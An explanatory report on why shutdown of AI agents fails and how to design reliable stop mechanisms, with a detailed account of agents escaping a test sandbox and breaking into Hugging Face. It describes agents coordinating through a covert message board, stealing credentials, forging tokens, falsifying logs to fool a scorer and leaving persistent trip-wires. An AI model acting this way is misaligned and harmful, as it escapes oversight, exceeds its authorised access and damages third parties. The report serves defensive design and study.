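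How much a cancellation achieves depends on how far the task has progressed. An operator can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed. Once another service has accepted the task, it may sit in a queue that persists after the agent stops. A running task may already have passed credentials to others, and a task close to completion may take its final action before the cancellation arrives. Revoking a credential can also come too late, because some systems check credentials only when they prepare a transaction, not when they carry it out.

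Zhu and Wang tested whether actions scheduled before a shutdown would still go through afterwards. They did in all three runs without a barrier at the service performing the action. In two of these, the controller only sent a cancellation, and in the third it only withdrew the task's authority centrally. The action did not go through in two other runs, where the service had its own barrier against work from the cancelled task. These were small constructed tests, so they show how the failure happens but don't measure how often.

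### Work survives, or the system comes back

Sub-agents can keep running after their parent agent stops, as they did in the invoice case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a sign that the organisation isn't properly tracking its agents' identities and life cycles, and recommends that interrupting a parent agent also interrupt its sub-agents. Otherwise, someone may have to stop each sub-agent separately, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out.

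Unfinished tool calls also make an agent harder to end than an ordinary process, according to *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026). In OpenClaw, for example, if a user interrupts the agent while it waits for a background command, the agent stops waiting but the command keeps running.

Redundancy causes a different failure, in which the stop works but other software undoes it. To keep a service running through crashes, engineers configure the control plane to maintain a set number of instances. If one disappears, the control plane starts another, even if somebody killed the first on purpose, because it can't distinguish that from a crash. Kubernetes, for instance, replaces a deleted pod if the pod belongs to a group with a set number of copies. To stop the group, the administrator has to set that number to zero instead of deleting pods one at a time.

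The same thing can happen on a home computer. The standard setup for OpenClaw installs its gateway as a system service "so it stays running". The operating system can restart such a service after its process ends, so the owner needs to stop the service, not just the process. Task queues can also undo a shutdown. Many of them give an unfinished task to another worker when the first one stops responding, because they can't distinguish a worker that someone has shut down from one that has crashed.

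A system that people deliberately resume may also come back in a different state. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined suspending and later resuming an agent's session. Scheduled tasks persisted, so jobs from before the pause could still run. The resumed session did not inherit its earlier permission mode, the setting that governs what the agent may do without asking. A user who had restricted the agent before the pause therefore could not rely on that restriction afterwards. The agent also accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as a message from the user.

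### The stop does harm of its own

A stop can injure people or cause losses even when it works as intended. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without good reason can hurt riders. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives the example of a high-stakes setting where terminating an agent would cause a significant economic loss. The stop itself can also be faulty, as the internet company Cloudflare found on 5 December 2025.

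Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. That morning its engineers were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability when they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. The tool had no effect on customers, so they decided to turn it off with a kill switch Cloudflare had built to disable misbehaving filter rules quickly. Staff had used the switch several times before, and the engineers followed the standard procedure.

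But they had never used it on this type of rule. According to Cloudflare (2025), the switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code looked for the rule's result, found nothing and failed. The error had been in the code for years. On the affected servers, almost every request for a customer's website returned an error page. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as caused by a system designed to improve reliability.

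Cloudflare normally rolls out changes gradually, so that a bad one affects few customers before somebody catches it. The kill switch used a faster system that reached every server within seconds. A kill switch needs that speed in an emergency, but here it spread the error across the network before anyone could intervene.

### Causes that several failures share

Some shutdown controls depend on the system they are supposed to stop. Cloudflare's kill switch ran inside the same software that handled its customers' traffic, so an error in one broke the other. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate when the firm most needed them. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to end a background process by asking the agent to kill it, which won't work if the agent has stopped responding. Shared credentials and networks create the same dependence. If an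 agent has flooded a network, a stop order sent over that network may arrive late or not at all.

Controls that nobody tests can also stop working as the software around them changes. Knight broke Power Peg's counter by moving it and would have found the fault by retesting. Even regular use tests only the cases people have tried, as Cloudflare's switch shows. Formal reviews can miss such faults too. Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering how SMARS might malfunction. The firm had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

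A shutdown can also stall if nobody is clearly responsible for the decision. At Knight, senior staff watched the positions grow while technicians worked on the software, and neither group had a procedure specifying when to disconnect. For AI agents, the decision may be split among several companies that each control only part of the system. Giving everyone the authority to stop the system isn't enough. Any rider who passed the man trapped on the escalator near Boston could have pressed the stop button, but nobody did for more than twenty minutes.

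Finally, people may hesitate to shut a system down because they fear the consequences of a false alarm. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted service to Knight's customers on the first day of the new programme. Whoever orders a shutdown is likely to answer for the interruption, and if the shutdown comes early enough, nobody can show how much damage it prevented. But waiting can cost far more. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute that SMARS kept trading.

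## What did OpenAI's July 2026 incident show about stopping agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to stop such activity and didn't take them. They began shutting things down on 19 July and took ten days to find the last piece still running.

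OpenAI's August technical report gives the times of many of these events to the minute. At each step, the obstacle to stopping the agents was one of four things: *detection* (nobody noticed), *decision* (somebody noticed but nobody ordered a stop), *reach* (the stop didn't cover everything) or *verification* (nobody could confirm that everything had stopped).

### The intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and left off many of the safeguards it uses on its public models to measure the agents' full abilities. Between 8 and 13 July, agents that should have worked alone used Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software, as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users'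 credentials exposed online, ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

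OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to resist shutdown. They were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up. A few refused to take part. Another initially held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

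### Two warnings without a stop

Agents were using the message board before the July tests. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the service to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed that some agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. This information did not reach the people who later led the response to the July outage, and no one asked the people who could have ordered a stop to decide whether to do so.

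On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing the research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The failure was in what the staff decided. They had an alert and knew which run was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing. They seem to have missed how far the agents had got, since agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before and kept using it until 4 July. These staff also knew about the board, but OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not, even though two groups of colleagues had seen it in use by then.

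OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. This matters because the right remedy depends on their reasons. The staff may have thought that a hacking test was bound to set off security alerts, in which case they needed a clear rule about which boundaries an agent must never cross. If they were reluctant to lose the results of an expensive run, they needed explicit backing to stop it.

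*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and its accompanying blog post says they "should have".

### Back in service after two days

Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory was running by the early hours of 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

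The repair had some effect. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But about 35 hours later, just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents used the service to reach a public website, and by that afternoon they had started a new message board.

The takedown had affected the service, its credentials and, as a side effect, the old messages, but it had not changed the model. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced agents' use of improvised channels, and the research model had trained during the weeks when earlier agents were using the first board. New instances were therefore already inclined to look for such channels. OpenAI had fixed a security flaw in one service without yet understanding that its agents were getting out of their sandboxes and working together. Restarting was arguably the weakest decision of that week, since nobody had established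 why the agents had behaved as they did.

OpenAI then failed to detect the intrusion. It acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's staff and agents had detected and stopped the activity on their systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

Many of the attacking agents had already stopped by then, for unknown reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of them, including every central coordinator the researchers had identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. The agents came from two batches that started at different times, so the cause was not simply an equal time limit on each agent. There is no known order to stop them, and other agents kept attacking Hugging Face into 13 July.

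### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents also took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the first stop, one agent completed its assigned challenge.

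Detection worked this time, and the responders could end the runs once they decided to. Most of the delay came while they worked out what the alert meant, because nothing in it pointed to ExploitGym at first. Knight Capital's technicians also kept investigating while the damage grew, but they knew which system to disconnect. OpenAI's responders had to find the responsible workload among many, and the company had no finished tool for halting a whole class of workloads at once.

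### What the agents left behind

Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had set up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods created by agents, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. The account an agent had created on the afternoon of 19 July lasted until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after the first stop.

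Later agents can use leftovers like these. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking those credentials would have achieved little while the key still worked, because the agents could have issued more.

Wijk and colleagues describe automated "trip-wires" that agents set up to learn how the test was scored. These were meant to keep working after the agents that made them had stopped. When an agent submitted its answer and its run ended, its trip-wire sent information back to the message board for the other agents.

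On 20 July, OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere, cut off outbound network access for the research sandboxes and removed Artifactory from that environment. It wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the entire cluster. Rebuilding is slow and disruptive, but responders who replace everything that could contain a foothold don't have to find each one, as they would if they were deleting accounts one by one.

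### The checkpoint that was still running

Stopping one evaluation left the models available for other work. According to the technical report, by 23 July every workload that used the research model's family was "reported shut down", and staff had locked the weights. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another *checkpoint* (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family, which meant the report of a complete shutdown had been wrong for six days.

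On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and *inference* (running a trained model to produce output) for the research model behind the incident and for models derived from it. If every workload in the family had ended by 23 July, there should have been no inference on that model left to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The earlier report may have covered only listed workloads, or the 25 July step may have been partly a formal ban on new work. The stray checkpoint remained after both the reported end of workloads and the 25 July step.

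The obstacle was verification as well as reach, because confirming that every workload on a list has stopped does not show whether anything missing from the list is still running. Training a model can produce many checkpoints, and OpenAI describes this one as "low-traffic", so it would have been easy to overlook among busier systems. Finding it required a search for running copies that did not rely on the list, for example by checking the machines for the weights or the servers' records for requests. Until someone had done that search, the proper verdict on Zhu and Wang's scale would have been *indeterminate*.

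OpenAI reports no harm from the checkpoint and doesn't explain how it was discovered. The company moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

Finding out what the agents had done took longer than stopping them. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had warned dozens of outside organisations about its models' activity and was still reviewing past activity.

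### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's August plan puts a time limit on investigations like the one on 19 July. Automated monitors examine agents' actions and *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

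Under the new rule, doubt alone is a reason to pause a run. In June, a run continued because nobody thought stopping it was required. The rule suits internal testing, where a needless pause delays researchers but doesn't interrupt a service that customers depend on.

Whether the rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June depends on how OpenAI would have graded that alert. The company lists violating a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert. Agents probing a network during a hacking test might not have qualified, and OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August. The rule also relies on people to carry it out. OpenAI said it was working on a system that would terminate the evaluation if nobody answered the page within a short time.

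OpenAI was also developing tools to halt work across the company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation, so that responders wouldn't have to track down each run. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. Its eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company tested this retrospectively on an incident it had already studied closely, and says it used hindsight to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. The result is encouraging because the monitor could evidently recognise these agents' reasoning as dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour or how many false alarms it would raise.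 Paging staff also doesn't guarantee that they will stop the agents. Staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue.

### From a plan to a 35-second switch

OpenAI has since put much of the plan into practice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models, during which staff strengthened security and extended monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold for longer.

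In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced that frontier training was resuming in offline environments. The company had used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, so OpenAI still needed a reliable way to stop any model that got past the improved containment.

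In November, OpenAI introduced a central system that tracks research workloads and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research workload that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate that delay.

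Control Room is also fail-safe. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default until Control Room is working again. In November this protection covered all research on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to act. On 19 July, a switch this fast would have shortened the final step but not the five and a half hours before it. It would also have left the six pods and 22 administrator accounts in place, although the agents could no longer have used them without a model to generate their next action.

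A central record of research workloads might have exposed the stray checkpoint sooner. But Control Room stops a job by its identifier, so someone still has to recognise that the job belongs to the model they want to shut down.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI's systems now stop work automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. An automatic stop suits this event because there is no legitimate reason for a model in an offline environment to be online, and responders have little to interpret. Monitoring has also expanded to cover all internal uses in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

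### What outsiders were able to check

Nearly all of this shutdown record comes from OpenAI. The company asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. It also invited the three investigators: Wijk and Cotra from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

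Their seven questions were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they concealed it. They did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI set a review period that ended on 13 July, six days before the first halt, so it did not cover the claims about 20, 23, 25 or 29 July. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out.

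They could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which it had selected. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied more, for a total of about 1,300, which they believe cover the vast majority of the relevant agents.

The investigators could not question the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. A thorough shutdown can hinder an investigation, even unintentionally. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

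OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. It allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. US Representative Greg Casar is in dispute with OpenAI over logs that the company has withheld.

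Having the logs would not settle every question, because the agents had falsified some of them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had disguised which command it ran or faked the result. The agents did this to fool the test's automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to deceive human investigators. The investigators found only small and obvious trials, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

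OpenAI's own report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may be compatible, because the agents had interfered with the software that carries out commands, so a log could record a false result even if nobody altered the log afterwards. Either way, someone trying to confirm a shutdown could be misled, so the evidence has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach.

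The archive of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed the archive in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

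## What must a shutdown mechanism be like to work reliably?

Knight Capital had no rule for when to disconnect its router, Yue typed her orders to the model she wanted to stop, and OpenAI had no finished tool for halting a whole class of workloads. The ten requirements in the table come from failures like these. Each adds cost, and an agent that drafts newsletters justifies less spending than one that moves money.

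| Requirement | Failure it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the controlled system | One fault or intruder disables the system and its switch together | Separate machines, accounts and networks, and people to maintain them |
| No reliance on the model's cooperation | The model ignores, misreads or never receives the order | Every action must pass through a control outside the model |
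| Fail-safe default | The switch breaks and the system runs on | Harmless faults also interrupt the service |
| Authenticated orders | An impostor stops the system, or restarts it | A lost key or failed login can delay a real stop |
| Named authority with deputies | People see the problem and wait for someone else to act | Someone on call at all hours, whom managers will back after a needless stop |
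| Adjustable scope | Staff hesitate because the only stop is too broad | More controls to build and test, and a risk of stopping too little |
| Bounded time to stop | Activity continues for an unknown time after the order | Frequent checks, and limits on long-running actions |
| No restart without approval | Automatic recovery undoes the stop | Longer outages after false alarms |
| Preservation of evidence | Nobody can establish what happened or whether it ended | Storage, and sensitive data that the operator must protect |
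| Safe final state | The stop injures someone or corrupts records | A fallback that is ready at all times |

### Controls the agent can't reach

An agent that shares a machine or a credential with its kill switch may be able to disable the switch. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that an agent could do this because shutdown is an obstacle to the goal it is optimising for, even if it has no wish to survive. Lu therefore puts the monitor, the controls and the records outside the agents' sandbox. NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware design, monitors agents from a separate "trust domain", so an agent that takes over the host computer should not also gain control of the monitor. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

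Simple software can hold back an agent cleverer than itself because, according to Lu, checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the agent's task. For example, a rule that blocks every connection to the internet works without understanding what the agent is planning. Such rules can't prevent every kind of harm, since none of them can tell a forged invoice from a real one.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) studies the opposite approach, an "external" kill switch made of text in the web pages or tool outputs an agent reads. A website owner could use one against an attacking agent without access to its harness. But the text works only if the model complies, and anyone else who controls what an agent reads could use the same method to halt a legitimate agent. It might serve as a last resort for outsiders, but an operator has better options.

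One of these is a gate outside the agent's framework. When Khan tested the approval controls in popular frameworks, the most common fault was what he calls a "sibling leak": an agent proposes two actions in the same step, and the framework pauses one for approval but lets the other go ahead. An email, for example, may already have been sent by the time the operator clicks "reject". With live models and unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs had this fault. Khan's gate, SoundGate, holds actions until a person decides and rejects any further actions from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each write.

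That result depends on *complete mediation*, meaning that every action with an outside effect goes through the gate. If the agent can also reach the payment records from a command line, the gate does not protect them. The operator has to find and close every route around the gate, and do so again whenever someone adds a tool.

### Stop messages and renewable permissions

Suppose a gate stands between the invoice agent and its tools. The gate could pass the agent's calls until a *stop message* arrives, or only while it has a *renewable permission*, which engineers often call a lease. Each permission lasts 60 seconds, and every 20 seconds the gate requests a new one from an issuer, a small program on separate machines.

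The stop message is quicker than the renewable permission as long as nothing breaks. The accountant presses a button, a controller sends the message, and the gate checks the signature and closes, perhaps within a second. With the renewable permission, she marks the run as stopped at the issuer. The issuer refuses the next request, and the gate closes when the last permission runs out, 40 to 60 seconds after her order.

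| Event | Runs until a stop message arrives | Runs only while permission is renewed |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails | The agent keeps working wherever it still has a connection, and no order can reach the gate | The gate closes within 60 seconds, even if the agent was doing nothing wrong |
| The controller or issuer crashes | The agent keeps working, and nobody can stop it this way until someone repairs the controller | The gate closes within 60 seconds, as does every other gate that depends on the same issuer |
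| Someone forges a message | A forged stop order halts legitimate work | A forged permission keeps the agent running after the operator has stopped it |

The pseudocode below implements the renewable permission. Times are in seconds.

```
# GATE: between the agent and its tools
# An authorised person approves the run and starts the gate
expires = clock() + 60
stopped = false

every 20 seconds, unless stopped:
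    asked  = clock()
    number = new_random_number()
    reply  = ask_issuer(run_id, number)      # there may be no reply
    if signed_by_issuer(reply, run_id, number):
        expires = asked + 60

before each tool call:
    if stopped or clock() >= expires or not in_scope(call):
        refuse(call)
    else:
        execute(call)

as soon as clock() >= expires:
    stopped = true                # only a new approval clears this
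    enter_safe_state()

# ISSUER: on separate machines, with the only copy of the signing key
on request (run_id, number):
    if approved(run_id) and not halted(run_id) and monitor_working(run_id):
        return sign(run_id, number)
```

The gate counts the 60 seconds from when it sends its request, so nobody can lengthen a permission by delaying the reply. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old reply. One lost reply does no harm, because another request follows 20 seconds later. The issuer also withholds permission when the monitor isn't working, which implements Lu's rule that a test must stop if its operators lose adequate monitoring.

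Forgery is the main weakness of renewable permissions, as it is of chip licences. A forged stop message can at worst cause an unwanted halt, but a forged permission can result in an agent that nobody can stop, and the agent itself may be the forger. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face found a key for signing identity tokens among the company's stored secrets and used it to issue their own valid, short-lived tokens. The signing key therefore has to stay on the issuer's machines, and the gate should have only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

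If the issuer crashed, every agent would stop at once, so a large operator will want several issuers. But a stop order then has to reach all of them, because any issuer that missed it would keep renewing the permission. Adding issuers therefore makes the stop less reliable unless they have to agree on each renewal, which adds delay.

An operator can combine the two designs, so that a signed stop message from the issuer closes the gate at once if it arrives, and the permission expires anyway if it doesn't. Sub-agents should get permissions derived from their parent's, so that cancelling the parent's permission also cancels all those derived from it. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes this kind of revocation for credentials.

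Research prototypes are not yet finished systems. *LeaseGuard* (2026) controls privileged agents' access to resources that other work is using. It issues short-lived tokens that each allow one operation on one resource and leave a receipt. Its tests used a synthetic benchmark and two small models. They did not settle how to renew permission for long tasks or whether someone could reuse a token after a restart.

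### The time budget

An operator can estimate how long an agent will keep acting by adding up four delays:

*total time = detection + decision + delivery + expiry of remaining permissions*

The Hugging Face break-in provides a rate of activity for this sum. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its own timeline. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, so the agents averaged about 163 actions an hour over 107.8 hours.

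At that rate, the agents would take about 80 more actions during the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows staff to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If both steps took the full half hour, the agents would take about 163 actions before anyone gave an order. They would take only one or two more in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's new switch needs.

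The average is misleading, partly because the agents' activity was very uneven. noze's daily counts range from 1,130 on the last, partial day to 7,677 on 11 July. At the 11 July rate of about 320 actions an hour, the agents would take 160 actions during a decision that lasted half an hour. On 10 July, when they were mostly looking around, they would have taken about 24.

Some actions also matter more than others. According to OpenAI, agents uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 on 11 July. Three minutes later they got one of Hugging Face's servers to open it, and by 05:04 working credentials for the company's systems were on the agents' message board. A shutdown decision that started at the upload and took half an hour would have come one minute too late to prevent this.

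The count covers only the actions that investigators could recover. It combines the work of hundreds of agents, so stopping one agent would barely have changed it. It also includes the preparations. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account to say that activity inside its own infrastructure lasted about two and a half days.

Detection can take far longer than any of the other steps. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but the company's systems didn't connect them or raise their priority. Waiting for credentials to expire can be just as slow if nobody has planned for it. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens from OpenAI's Artifactory service that were valid for a year, so waiting for them to expire would have delayed shutdown until July 2027. *AI Identity* (2026) finds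 that agents' tokens typically last longer than tokens for people's sessions, and that ordinary expiry is too coarse for how fast agents act. At the average rate of the July attack, agents could take 163 actions on a one-hour token after the operator stops renewing it, and three on a 60-second permission.

An action already in progress, such as a bulk payment, can continue for minutes after the permission ends. The operator can break long actions into short ones, or have the payment service check the permission again just before the money leaves.

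When the total time is still too long, the operator can slow the agent down. Perez compares this to railways, where rules can't change the physics of braking, but speed limits and spacing between trains can ensure that trains have enough room to stop. Suppose the invoice company could recover 20 wrongful payments but not 100, and needs an hour to detect a problem and stop the agent. It should cap the agent at 20 payments an hour. Since detection may take much longer than expected, the company should also cap the total, for example by making the agent wait for a person's approval after 20 payments.

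### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger removes most of the decision time. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested one on a group of attacking agents, using a decoy credential. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the system could cut off one without affecting the others. Three agents used the decoy 39, 54 and 59 seconds after it was served, and each lost its access immediately on first use. Almost all of the delay was therefore the time the agents took to use the decoy. The gateway refused 58 later requests from the three, while other agents kept their access.

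The same experiments produced a false stop. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy it found on a debugging page, and lost its access. An attacker who recognised the decoy could cause false stops deliberately by leaving it where a company's own agents would pick it up. Anyone who can trigger an automatic stop has some control over the system.

Even an accurate monitor will mostly stop harmless work if dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a company starts 10,000 runs a day, one of them dangerous, and its monitor wrongly stops one in every thousand harmless runs. It will stop about ten harmless runs for each dangerous one it catches. The harm is small if each false stop pauses a research job for a few minutes, but not if it interrupts patient care.

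People can judge context. They may know that a colleague scheduled a security test for that morning, or that an odd payment is a refund. But they are slow and bad at monitoring. Perez reviews research finding that attention fades when a process rarely needs intervention, and that people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. A study he cites examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of algorithms and concluded that the policies relied on checks people can't perform.

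People are also open to persuasion. Perez reports that when models tried to undermine their human overseers in experiments, they succeeded as much because the overseers became inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilled. An agent might say that it has almost finished and that stopping now would corrupt the data, and it might be right. The person on duty can pause the agent first, then check the claim against records that the agent didn't write.

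For most systems, the best arrangement is probably an automatic pause that is narrow and easy to reverse, with people deciding whether to resume or take broader action. Perez notes that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself first and then call a person. The investigation still takes half an hour, but the agents don't take 80 more actions in the meantime. Some monitors may even act before the harm occurs. In a study Perez cites, one monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred.

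Choosing the trigger is harder in research, where people want to see what an agent will do next. Dubach recommends stopping a run whenever it crosses a trust boundary, even if the behaviour is interesting. Lu would let the run continue past the inner boundary of a test if a separately enforced outer boundary still holds and the evaluators can see what the agent is doing. Lu's rule yields more knowledge, but it requires the outer boundary to be truly independent. Dubach's rule is safer for an operator who can't rule out a way around that boundary, like the one OpenAI's agents found through Artifactory.

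### Who may stop and who may restart

The person on duty should be able to stop an agent without anyone else's approval, and so should a deputy. Suppose each of them can respond within five minutes 90% of the time, independently of the other. If either can stop the agent, the chance that it is stopped within five minutes is 99%, compared with 81% if both must agree.

A *two-person rule*, which requires two authorised people to approve an action, makes stopping less reliable. It suits restarting much better, because the agent is already halted and a delay does less damage. If each reviewer wrongly approves one in ten unsafe restarts, and they judge independently, both will approve only one in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer trusts the first.

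The two-person rule may still suit a very broad stop, such as closing a whole data centre, because a mistaken or deceived employee could otherwise order it alone. In that case, one person should be able to order narrower stops while waiting for the second person to approve the broad one.

The same difference applies to authentication. Khan's gate can enforce a decision, but the company must ensure that the decision came from its operator. A light check is enough for a narrow pause, since a false order does little harm and a forgotten password could do a lot. An order to resume should require the strictest check available. The company should also keep a second way to issue stop orders that uses a different login system, in case the incident involves the first one.

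Requiring approval for a restart does little if software can restart the agent without it. The operator has to turn off automatic recovery for anything it deliberately stops, and check whether the agents have set up their own. At Hugging Face, the intruders had built self-restarting processes across eleven machines. Credentials from before the stop shouldn't work after it. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in sandboxes, issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones.

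Even an approved restart can repeat work. Khan found that some frameworks resume a paused step from its beginning, so the agent repeats any action it took in that step before the pause. The invoice agent, for example, could pay a supplier twice. The reviewers should check what the agent had already done, and give each payment a unique number so that the bank can reject a duplicate.

The reviewers need evidence to decide on a restart, and a hurried shutdown can destroy that evidence. Stanford Law School's catalogue of controls specifies a kill switch that captures the agent's state and writes to a log that nobody can alter. Capturing the state shouldn't delay the shutdown. The operator can first cut off the agent's permissions and network access, then freeze its processes, copy their memory and end them. If freezing fails, ending the processes matters more than preserving their memory.

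Dubach recommends recording model actions, tool calls, logins and network traffic on one clock, so that investigators can put them in order. Investigators should keep the raw records as well as any summaries. The agents in the July attack disguised their traffic, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

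### When an abrupt halt is dangerous

For an agent that works only with records, a safe final state is usually one with no half-finished changes. Databases have long offered *transactions*, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. If the invoice agent updates a supplier's address and bank details in one transaction, a stop in the middle leaves the old record intact. Perez notes that many deployed agents lack such safeguards.

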